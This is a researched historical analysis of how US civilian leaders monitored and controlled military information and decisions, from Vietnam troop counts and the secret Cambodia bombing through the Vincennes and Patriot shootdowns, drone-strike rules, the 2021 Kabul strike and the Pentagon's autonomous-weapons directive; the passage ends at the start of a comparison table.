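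Johnson controlled where the bombs fell by choosing targets, but this did not show him whether the bombing was weakening North Vietnam. McNamara doubted the military's claims of progress and asked the CIA for a private assessment. In August 1966 its analysts concluded that the bombing and other planned measures were unlikely to deter the North Vietnamese, according to the CIA's history of its dealings with Vietnam policymakers. A year later McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that he and Johnson had approved 302 of the 359 targets the chiefs recommended, and that hitting the other 57 would not win the war. The senators sided with the generals, and Johnson approved more targets.

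### How many enemy soldiers?

McNamara also doubted the official count of enemy forces in South Vietnam. The American command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, put the total at 292,000 in May 1967. CIA analysts thought it was about 500,000. The two sides agreed fairly closely on regular troops but not on irregulars, who included guerrillas and part-time village militias.

Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found a captured document that put the guerrillas and militia in one province at 50,000. The official figure was 4,500, he recalled in *The Uncounted Enemy*, a 1982 CBS documentary. The military command's national figure for irregulars went back to a rough guess from early 1962. The CIA memorandum *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* explains that Washington's analysts had "largely deferred" to the command for years because it had more raw intelligence and more staff.

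In April 1967 McNamara took the unusual step of asking the CIA for its own regular counts. Richard Helms, the agency's director, wanted a single figure that the military would also accept. In September he sent George Carver, his adviser on Vietnam, to Saigon to negotiate one. Carver cabled that Westmoreland's officers seemed to be under orders not to go above 300,000. A few days later Carver accepted most of their position.

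| Estimate | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Command in Saigon, May 1967 | Regulars, political workers and 100,000 to 120,000 irregulars | 292,000 |
| CIA, early to mid-1967 | The same groups, with 250,000 to 300,000 or more irregulars | About 500,000 |
| Saigon agreement, September 1967 | Military forces, without the militias; 85,000 political workers listed separately | 249,000 |
| Intelligence estimate, November 1967 | 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas | At most 208,000 |

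The negotiators settled the argument by leaving the militias out of the count. The November estimate mentioned in its text that the enemy's full strength was considerably greater, but its summary and table gave only the lower figures. An official who remembered the previous year's total of 285,000 to 305,000 would have thought the enemy had lost about a third of its forces.

The command had a reasonable argument for excluding villagers who fought part-time and often had few weapons. But its officers were also worried about press coverage. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in August that including the militias would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, when the command had been giving reporters a figure of 299,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower count in Saigon, later admitted that he had not believed it.

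At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and bases across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Carver argued that their failure to sustain it showed the agreed figures had been about right. About 80,000 troops took part in the first attacks, a number that was possible even under the November estimate, so Tet did not prove Adams right, but it did discredit the impression Westmoreland had given the press in November that the enemy was in decline.

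CBS accused Westmoreland's command of conspiring to hide the enemy's strength. Westmoreland sued, then withdrew the case in 1985. According to the CIA's history, the White House also preferred the lower figures. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, warned him that reporters would seize on the earlier underestimate. McNamara had obtained an independent count, but Helms gave it up in negotiations, partly because he was already fighting the military over whether the bombing worked. Johnson knew about the dispute, but members of Congress who read only the summary would hardly have noticed it.

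### Bombing Cambodia in secret

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon ordered B-52 bombers to attack North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. The campaign lasted fourteen months and involved more than 3,600 bomber flights. Nixon told a few sympathetic members of Congress and hid it from the rest.

In the deception described by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*, crews were briefed on targets in South Vietnam, and controllers redirected them to Cambodia in flight. Major Hal Knight, who supervised radar crews on the ground, received the real coordinates from a courier, according to American Heritage. After each raid he burned the true records, while false ones went into the Pentagon's computers. Selected officials received accurate reports through a separate channel.

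An auditor comparing the bombing reports with the original flight plans would have found that they matched, because both named the same false targets. The New York Times reported raids in Cambodia as early as May 1969, but the official records contradicted it. The deception lasted until Knight wrote to a senator and, in July 1973, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary when the raids took place, had denied for three weeks that he ordered any falsification. The committee then released a secret memorandum from November 1969 that showed he had approved it, according to TIME's *The World*. In this case, the officers who wrote false reports were obeying their civilian superiors.

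Congress could have stopped the raids on Cambodia in 1969 by refusing to fund them, if more of its members had known about them. It used that power in the summer of 1973 to end all American bombing there. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against impeaching Nixon for concealing the earlier campaign.

### A sergeant's letter

In late 1971, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American aircraft over North Vietnam could attack only if the enemy fired on them or activated radar against them. Officers called such attacks "protective reaction" strikes. General John Lavelle, who commanded the Air Force in Vietnam, believed the enemy had linked its radars so that they were in effect always tracking his aircraft. He concluded that the rules allowed his pilots to strike whenever they flew over North Vietnam.

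When Lavelle saw a mission report that read "No reaction", he told a subordinate that they could not report that, because the radar had been active. According to WUTC (2012), the message became garbled between his headquarters and an air base in Thailand. Intelligence staff at the base began inventing enemy fire. One of them, a 23-year-old sergeant named Lonnie Franks, wrote to Senator Harold Hughes in early 1972 that he and others had been falsifying reports.

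The Air Force found 28 unauthorised strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and removed Lavelle. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to retire him as a major general, two ranks below the one he had held. Nixon said publicly that nobody had authorised the strikes. In private he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he felt uneasy about pushing Lavelle into them and then letting him take the blame.

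White House recordings that became available decades later explain this remark. The Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010) reported that in early 1972 Nixon and Kissinger had decided to allow more strikes on North Vietnam without telling Congress. FindLaw notes that on one recording Nixon widened "protective" reactions to include "preventative" ones, which meant attacking before the enemy fired. In 2007 Laird wrote that he had told Lavelle to apply the rules liberally. *Lavelle and the Nixon Tapes* relates that President Barack Obama asked the Senate in August 2010 to restore Lavelle's rank. The Senate did not do so, and Lavelle's supporters were still asking in September 2026.

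The recordings help Lavelle less than his supporters suggest. Nixon widened the rules on 3 February 1972, but Lavelle's disputed strikes had begun the previous November. His defence for the earlier strikes depends on Laird's spoken encouragement, and neither Nixon nor Laird told him that his staff could report enemy fire that had not happened. Still, the Senate punished Lavelle for a policy that Nixon shared, while Nixon kept his own part secret.

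### Monitoring and punishment

Peter Feaver's principal-agent theory concerns how civilians discover that officers are "shirking" and what happens next. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want in the way civilians want it. They shirk when they disobey, but also when they delay an order, leak a plan in order to block it, or exaggerate what an option they dislike would require.

Civilians can monitor officers closely, which takes time and may irritate competent ones, or leave them alone and risk missing a problem. They monitor more when it is easy and when they think the officers' goals differ from their own.

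If civilians detect half of all shirking but punish only one in five of the officers they catch, the chance of punishment is one in ten, so deterrence again requires a penalty of more than ten times the gain from shirking. If better monitoring catches 90% of shirking, the required penalty falls to about 5.6 times the gain. If civilians instead leave monitoring unchanged and punish four-fifths of those they catch, it falls to 2.5 times. A president who can watch every operation will not get much more obedience if officers think he is afraid to dismiss a popular general.

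Feaver used this to explain why American officers resisted civilians more openly in the 1990s than during most of the Cold War. Civilians still monitored officers closely, but officers expected less punishment from Bill Clinton, whose standing with the military was poor.

Political scientists call routine monitoring, such as audits, inspections and hearings, "police patrols", and they call it a "fire alarm" when someone else notices a problem and tells the overseers. Franks and Knight both raised fire alarms. Fire alarms require little effort from legislators, but they depend on someone with direct knowledge who is willing to complain. The Air Force removed Lavelle within weeks of Franks's letter, while Knight came forward almost three years after the secret campaign ended.

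The theory works less well when civilians disagree among themselves. The officers who falsified the Cambodia records were working for Nixon but shirking their duty to Congress, so closer monitoring by the White House would only have made the deception more thorough.

### The Pentagon's second opinion on Iraq

Senior NSA officials resisted releasing Hanyok's Tonkin study because they feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify invading Iraq, according to a New York Times report quoted by the National Security Archive. An important difference is that Johnson had too little rival analysis in 1964, whereas civilians at the Pentagon produced their own in 2002.

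Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, had a small group of staff look for links between terrorist organisations and governments. In August and September 2002 his office told Donald Rumsfeld, CIA director George Tenet and White House officials that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a mature relationship. It also treated as fact a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers. The CIA doubted the meeting had happened, and later investigations found no working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

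Feith's staff had little evidence of their own and mostly reread reports that the intelligence agencies had collected, giving more weight to those the agencies distrusted. Their analysis therefore still relied on the CIA's sources, although it was independent of the CIA's judgment.

The version for the White House included a slide criticising how the agencies assessed such reports. Feith's office had left that slide out when it briefed Tenet, so he could not answer the criticism.

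In February 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office had given senior officials "alternative intelligence assessments" that did not clearly show how far they departed from the intelligence agencies' consensus. The inspector general concluded that this was legal and authorised but "inappropriate". Feith replied that his staff had been criticising intelligence, not producing it, and that policy officials ought to question the CIA.

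He was right that they should question it. In their October 2002 estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it had none. The CIA was broadly right about al-Qaeda but wrong about the weapons, so a civilian could not have done well by always trusting either the CIA or its rivals. Feith's office would have been more useful if it had told the White House which of its claims the CIA disputed and why.

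### The decision to send more troops

By late 2006 Iraq was close to civil war. General George Casey, the American commander there, wanted to hand responsibility to Iraqi forces and reduce the number of American troops. General John Abizaid, his superior at Central Command, also opposed a large reinforcement. Both thought more American troops would make the Iraqi government less willing to act for itself.

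President George W. Bush had accepted this advice for years. That autumn his National Security Council staff, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs each reviewed the strategy. Retired General Jack Keane and analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that more troops could protect people in Baghdad. The reviewers could also compare the command's forecasts with the rising number of civilian deaths.

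The chiefs worried that reinforcements would exhaust the Army and leave few troops for another crisis. Bush went to the Pentagon on 13 December to hear them, and offered to enlarge the Army and Marine Corps. In January 2007 he announced that he would send five more combat brigades, a reinforcement that became known as the surge. Casey had wanted at most two, and Bush replaced him with General David Petraeus, who supported the plan.

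Feaver, who worked on the National Security Council staff during the review, later described the decision as partly a negotiation with the military, since Bush gave the chiefs something they wanted. Bush overruled the commanders responsible for the war, but other generals supported the new policy, so he could present it as their advice. Petraeus defended it before Congress that September.

About 900 American troops died in Iraq in 2007, the deadliest year of the war for them, and about 300 in 2008. Iraqi civilian deaths also fell steeply. Bush's supporters credit the surge, but Sunni tribes had begun turning against al-Qaeda before it started, a large Shia militia declared a ceasefire in August 2007, and sectarian killing had already divided much of Baghdad. The surge probably helped these changes last, but it did not produce the political settlement Bush had said it would make possible.

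### Deference by choice

Bush used rival advice to overrule his commanders, but presidents often hear such advice and still do what the military wants. Alice Hunt Friend and Sharon Weiner examined why in *Principals with Agency* by comparing three policy areas in which civilians had different access to information.

The military had a near monopoly on advice about special operations. Under Ronald Reagan, most senior officers wanted special operations forces to support conventional armies, while special operators wanted missions of their own. The special operators found allies in Congress after the 1983 invasion of Grenada, in which they suffered 68% of the American combat deaths. After the September 2001 attacks, they persuaded the Bush administration that their main purpose was to capture or kill terrorists. The CIA was the only outside source with similar experience, and the special operators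 placed their own people throughout its posts.

For cyber operations, civilians had plenty of experts outside the military, in technology companies and at the Department of Homeland Security. Bush's 2003 strategy focused on protecting networks. The Joint Staff's 2006 strategy described cyberspace as a place to fight and stressed the advantages of attacking. Obama also began with a defensive policy, but during his first year a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, an attack widely attributed to the United States and Israel. His administration later acknowledged cyber attacks on the Islamic State.

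The third area was nuclear policy, where Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and had advisers who agreed with him. In 2010 he considered promising that the United States would never use them first, but settled for vaguer language. In the next review, his staff tried a new way of questioning the military, naming specific numbers of warheads and asking what each would mean for the war plan. The military's own analysis showed that it could cover all the necessary targets with fewer warheads than the 1,550 a treaty with Russia allowed. The commanders said they would publicly support cuts only if Russia made them too, and Obama made none. In 2016 he again considered a no-first-use promise, along with cuts to land-based missiles, but gave up both.

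Civilians deferred in all three areas although the information differed, so Friend and Weiner conclude that a lack of information cannot explain why. They think the most likely explanation is political. Voters trust the military, a president who follows its advice can share the blame for failure, and one who rejects that advice may lose the military's support on other matters. Obama reportedly feared that if he defied the chiefs over warheads, he would lose their help on other issues. If this explanation is right, giving presidents more experts will do little to strengthen civilian control.

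The nuclear case supports them best, because Obama had a clear preference and even the military's analysis favoured it. But the secretaries of defence, state and energy also opposed a no-first-use promise in 2016, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs played only a small part in the decisive meeting, so Obama may have been deferring to his cabinet as much as to his generals.

The cyber case is weaker. Journalists have reported that the Stuxnet operation began under Bush, which would mean he had already approved an attack while his public strategy was still defensive. The study stresses the growing influence of the military's new Cyber Command, but the command did not begin operating until 2010, after the centrifuges had broken. Much of the record is secret, so it is hard to know whether Obama gave in to the military or found the operation attractive.

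The choice of cases also limits the conclusion. All three ended in deference, so they show that independent information is not enough to produce an override, but not that it makes no difference. To test whether it does, Friend and Weiner would have needed to compare what civilians knew in these cases with what they knew in cases where they prevailed, such as the missile crisis or the surge. Their cases are also all American. A prime minister whose party controls parliament, or a leader in a country where the army is unpopular, may have less to fear from disagreeing with generals.

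In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, asked President Barack Obama for about 40,000 more troops. White House staff came to believe that, of the options the military had offered, only the one it preferred was workable. Obama sent 30,000 and set a date to begin withdrawing them. In 2021 senior commanders favoured keeping about 2,500 troops in the country, but President Joe Biden withdrew them all. The Afghan government collapsed that August. Biden had argued against the larger reinforcement as vice-president in 2009, so he already knew the case against the generals. By 2021 most Americans wanted to leave and Donald Trump's administration had signed an agreement to withdraw, which made it politically easier for Biden to overrule his commanders.

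Every decision in the study took months or years, which gave generals time to lobby Congress and presidents time to count votes. A decision about a single strike may take minutes, and the public usually learns of it afterwards, if at all. A president who refuses a strike suffers less of the political damage that Friend and Weiner describe, but he also has less chance to discover that the report he received is wrong. Their study is therefore little guide to how much independent information would help a president decide on a strike.

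## Automated air defences and the review of drone strikes, 1988–2022

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, seven minutes after the airliner took off. All 290 people on board died. President Ronald Reagan heard about it two hours later, at 4:52 a.m. in Washington, when his staff believed the Navy had destroyed an Iranian fighter. Another five hours passed before they told him it seemed to have been an airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988).

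### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

Civilian officials had made their decisions about such an encounter months earlier. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. The US government then told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first, and in April 1988 Reagan also let them defend neutral merchant ships. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that the Secretary of Defense sent the Vincennes to the Gulf over the objection of Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy.

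The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, so the crew had to infer what each one was from its height, speed, route and radio signals.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for the US Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the shooting from the Vincennes's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. One of the ship's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

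| Minutes after take-off | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An operator reported a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| 4 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | Told the admiral that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
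| 6 | 16 miles away, at 11,230 feet and still climbing | Reported that it was descending; the captain decided to fire |
| 7 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

The crew made two main mistakes. The first was to attribute a military code to the airliner. An aircraft's transponder answers a radio signal with a code, and the airliner sent only a civilian one. The operator had to manually move the area his equipment was signalling, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code he received probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

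The second mistake was about altitude. One operator kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The large screen in front of Captain Will Rogers could not display altitude. His air-defence adviser could have checked the console at his own seat, but he trusted the men reporting to him and passed on what they said as fact. Two Navy medical specialists thought that the operator, convinced he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously interpreted the readings to fit an attack.

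Cox offers a simpler cause, a reused track number. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the Sides, had given the airliner different track numbers. The computers kept the frigate's and gave the discarded number to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, a crewman correctly answered that the aircraft, now the jet, was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty did not suggest this explanation, but his timeline partly supports it. About a minute before Rogers decided to fire, an operator called up the old number and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the tapes recorded about 385.

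Rogers sought approval three minutes before firing, when he told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, that he intended to shoot at an approaching F-14. Less agreed but told him to warn it first. Less had no usable data link to the Vincennes, so he had to rely on what Rogers told him. His review was almost worthless because it was based on the same mistaken information as Rogers's decision.

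The captain of the Sides watched the aircraft on his own radar and judged it harmless, and members of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. According to Cox, the captain did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with their better radar, knew more than he did.

The airliner's pilot did not answer ten radio warnings, seven of which were sent on a military frequency. The other three described an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, so a pilot busy with his climb would have had to work out that they were meant for him. Fogarty recommended that ships include the aircraft's transponder code in future warnings.

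### The tapes and the first official account

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that afternoon that the airliner had been outside its air corridor, descending towards the ship at about 450 knots, and that there were electronic indications of an F-14. Reagan called the shooting a "proper defensive action". Crowe's details resembled the ship's report, which gave an altitude of 7,800 feet and falling. The airliner did not descend through 7,800 feet until 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

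A courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, and analysts there had sent Fogarty preliminary results by 9 July. These showed that the airliner had climbed steadily, stayed inside its corridor and transmitted only the civilian code. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these findings with Crowe's statements point by point after the Pentagon released the report in August.

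Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system. But he found that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and recommended no punishment for anyone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal, and he censured the air-defence adviser for not checking it. Crowe disagreed because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and Rogers would have treated any unidentified aircraft on that course as a threat. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci sided with Crowe and told Crist to withdraw the censure. Reagan agreed with the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

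If Crowe was right, the operators' mistakes mattered less than the decision to put a cruiser with permissive rules so close to an airport. But Fogarty's inquiry did not focus on that decision, and Crowe defended it in his endorsement because the cruiser was the best defence against Iranian shore-based missiles. The published report also left out that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Less had not known this when he approved the attack on the gunboats. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, and he later admitted that this was wrong.

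### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from the ship's computer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, crews operating the Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, believed incorrect information from its computers.

The Patriot's main task in that war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and almost certainly succeeded each time. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

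In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*). The aircraft's identification transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, but it seemed to the aircrew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Patriot battery was operating alone, without its full communications equipment, and could not easily check its radar data against other units'. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

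In a statement in Hansard (2004), a British minister blamed the broad criteria that the Patriot's software used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, and rules of engagement that gave too little protection to aircraft without a working transponder. American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, disciplining the soldiers would have done little to prevent a repetition.

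On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. An officer who wanted to be prepared ordered a crew to switch its launchers to ready. The system was still set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so it fired.

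The Defense Science Board described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would make sense under heavy missile attack, when a hesitant crew might lose its battery and the people it was protecting. But Iraq fired few missiles, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

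With about 60 Patriot units in the field, friendly flights could have been observed up to 2.5 million times. At that number, an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three shootdowns. The real number was lower because not every unit could see every flight, but even an extremely reliable system can shoot down friendly aircraft if it has to identify enough of them.

The failure of the transponders was foreseeable. Exercises in the region had already shown that too few aircraft could identify themselves, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing recommended operating the Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", meaning batteries cut off from their headquarters. The board also asked for more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between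 air-defence systems. It was puzzled that the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

### Rules beforehand, records afterwards

No president or minister had time to review the decision to fire on any of these three aircraft, so civilian authorities had to rely on the rules and settings they had accepted beforehand and the records they demanded afterwards.

Some of these technical settings involve a political choice. Wide criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile make a battery less likely to miss a real one but more likely to shoot at a friendly aircraft. A defence minister should decide how to divide that risk between soldiers on the ground and airmen, especially when the airmen belong to an ally. To choose sensibly, the minister would need to know that the setting existed and have the results of the exercises.

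Records can correct a false account only if they cover the relevant facts and reach someone outside the command. The Vincennes tapes preserved the aircraft's movements but not what appeared on the displays used by Rogers and his adviser, so investigators could not tell exactly what the two men had looked at. The Defense Science Board often lacked enough data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and its full report is classified. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's aircraft because its commander had asked for a review of them.

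### Approving drone strikes in advance

A drone can watch a house for days before it fires, which gives civilian officials time to examine the case for a strike. In May 2013 President Barack Obama signed guidance for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", a category that then included Afghanistan. The government published the guidance, with redactions, in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

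The Pentagon or another agency first drafted a plan for operations in a particular country or region. Government lawyers and senior officials reviewed the plan, and the president approved it. The agency could then nominate a person as a target, but it had to set out the intelligence on him and explain why he posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

The agency's lawyers consulted lawyers elsewhere in the government and checked whether the strike was legal, while the National Counterterrorism Center assessed the intelligence. The deputies, the second-ranking officials of the departments and agencies concerned, then met to consider whether anyone could capture the suspect instead and how a strike might affect relations with other countries. If they agreed, the head of the agency that would carry out the strike could approve the target after the president had received notice. If senior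 officials disagreed, or the target was an American, the president decided.

Even after a name was approved, the operators could fire only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be injured or killed. The agency had to report the results of a strike, including any civilian deaths, to the White House within 48 hours.

This procedure gave civilians authority and time but less independent information, because the agency that proposed a strike usually supplied much of the evidence. State and Justice Department officials could question the agency's reasoning, but they had no people of their own near the target. The most senior review also took place before anyone knew who would be in the targeted building.

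In January 2015 a CIA drone strike on a compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom al-Qaeda had hidden there. Obama said that the strike had followed hundreds of hours of surveillance and that an initial assessment had found it fully consistent with the guidelines. The standard of near certainty did not protect the hostages because the operators could apply it only to people they knew or suspected were there.

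President Donald Trump replaced the guidance in October 2017. High-level officials no longer had to review each target, and commanders could choose targets under general rules for each country. A target no longer had to personally pose an imminent threat. The new rules still normally required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, but they allowed exceptions. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries had used a lower standard for adult men than for women and children.

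In October 2022 President Joe Biden restored the near-certainty standard and required the president's approval to add a person to the target list. His rules exempted Iraq and Syria, and strikes to defend American or partner forces. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits again and given commanders more freedom to choose whom to strike. All four sets of rules were presidential policy, so each new president could change them without a vote in Congress.

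### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The military expected another attack and had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August, drone crews followed one for about eight hours and then destroyed it in a courtyard. Commanders treated the strike as self-defence and needed only "reasonable certainty" about their target, a lower standard than the one Obama had set.

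Central Command said it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport and that large secondary explosions showed the car had carried explosives. When relatives and reporters said the missile had killed a family, the military promised to look into it. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the attack a "righteous strike".

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Reporters for the New York Times obtained security camera footage from his office and interviewed his colleagues and family. On 10 September they showed that he had spent the day driving colleagues around and that the suspicious containers he loaded into the car had apparently held water he was taking home. They found no blown-out walls or other signs of a second large explosion. The Washington Post published a similar analysis that day.

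A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, admitted the strike had been a "tragic mistake". It had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and he said Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any connection with Islamic State.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found that the crews had broken no law. He attributed the strike to confirmation bias and poor communication. Once the crews decided the car was a threat, they interpreted each stop and package as further evidence. The drone's video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child. CNN reported that CIA analysts warned of civilians in the area seconds before the missile hit, too late to stop it.

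In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of McKenzie and another general, neither of whom proposed punishing anyone. The case for leniency was that people had made honest mistakes under the threat of another bombing, and that punishing a few of them would not correct a faulty procedure. But the two generals commanded the forces involved, and no senior officer lost his post over the strike.

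In January 2023, the New York Times described records it had obtained by suing the military. They showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within about three hours had assessed that it had killed at least three children. The military therefore had evidence against its public account from the first day.

### What reporters and casualty monitors could add

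The reporters in Kabul had film from the ground and could ask Ahmadi's employer what his job was. Because this information was independent of Central Command's, they did not repeat its mistake about the car, even though their technology was no better than the drone crews'.

The military had seldom looked for such evidence in earlier wars. In December 2021 the journalist Azmat Khan published an investigation based on more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Military investigators had visited the site of the strike in only one case and had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. They relied mostly on the military's strike logs and video, which could show a collapsed roof but not the people under it.

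Casualty monitors do similar work on many more strikes. Airwars, a London group, collects local news, photographs and social media posts about reported deaths, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In 2016 the American government said that 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. The Bureau put the number of civilians killed in those years at 380 to 801.

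The monitors' mistakes could explain part of this gap. They cannot read classified intelligence, witnesses may describe a fighter as a civilian, and an armed group that controls a village can influence what its residents tell reporters. The government replied that it had information that outside groups lacked. But it published totals without a list of strikes, so nobody outside the government could compare the two counts case by case.

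Reporters also reach some places much more easily than others. Kabul was full of foreign journalists in August 2021, and Ahmadi worked for an organisation whose American president could vouch for him. A farmer killed in a remote part of Somalia would be much less likely to get that attention. Even in Kabul, the press could correct the account only after the strike had killed ten people.

### The civilian-harm plan of 2022

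In January 2022, after the Kabul strike and Khan's investigation, Austin ordered the Pentagon to write a plan for reducing civilian harm. He approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. The plan applied to military operations generally, including large wars, but not to CIA strikes.

The plan created about 150 posts. Some were for specialists at the combatant commands, who would advise on the risk to civilians while officers planned an operation and help assess reports of harm afterwards. Other teams would study where civilians lived and how they depended on infrastructure such as power stations, so that planners would consider effects beyond the building they meant to hit. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would collect lessons and train the commands.

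Several measures addressed the mistakes in Kabul. Commands had to look for ways to counter confirmation bias, for example by having someone challenge the identification of a target. They also had to give outsiders a way to report harm, and to consider evidence from journalists and aid groups alongside their own. A common database was meant to stop commands from keeping separate records that nobody could compare.

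The new staff could give civilian leaders better information than they had received about the Kabul strike, but most of the specialists would work for the commanders whose operations they examined. Unlike a reporter, an adviser inside a headquarters can object before a strike. However, the plan gave the specialists no power to stop an attack, so a commander could ignore them. Congress made the Center harder to abolish by writing it into law in December 2022, but the Pentagon later cut the staff who did this work.

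## Rules for autonomous weapons and tests of human judgment, 2012–2026

The drone crews in Kabul chose the white Corolla themselves. Since 2012 the Pentagon has also had a policy for weapons that can choose a target on their own. Under this policy, senior officials review a type of weapon before forces use it, but they do not review each attack. The policy works much like predelegation, because civilians decide in advance what commanders may do without asking again.

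### Two approvals for a new weapon

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. In January 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then in the same post, approved a revised version with the same title. Both are department policy rather than statute, so a later administration can rewrite them without a vote in Congress.

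Suppose the Navy wants a boat that hunts enemy ships by itself. Its engineers can do research and build prototypes freely. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the boat. Before the Navy puts it into service, it needs a second approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman. The under secretaries are civilians and the vice chairman is a senior officer. Because all three officials must agree at each stage, either civilian can block a weapon that the armed forces want.

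At the first approval, the reviewers look at the design and the plans for testing it. They check that the boat would finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that the design accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. At the second approval, they want evidence from realistic tests, including tests against an enemy trying to fool the system. They also check that operators have adequate training, that lawyers have completed a review, and that engineers could reprogram the boat quickly if it did something unintended.

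A working group of officials prepares the file for these reviewers, according to Michael Horowitz, who described the process to Breaking Defense when he ran the Pentagon office that receives the requests. Some of the group's members, such as the representative of the Pentagon's operational testing director, do not work for the service that wants the weapon. But the services carry out much of the testing, so the file is more likely to be read by independent officials than to rest on independent evidence.

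### Exemptions and the waiver

The 2023 revision kept the two approvals and changed several details.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
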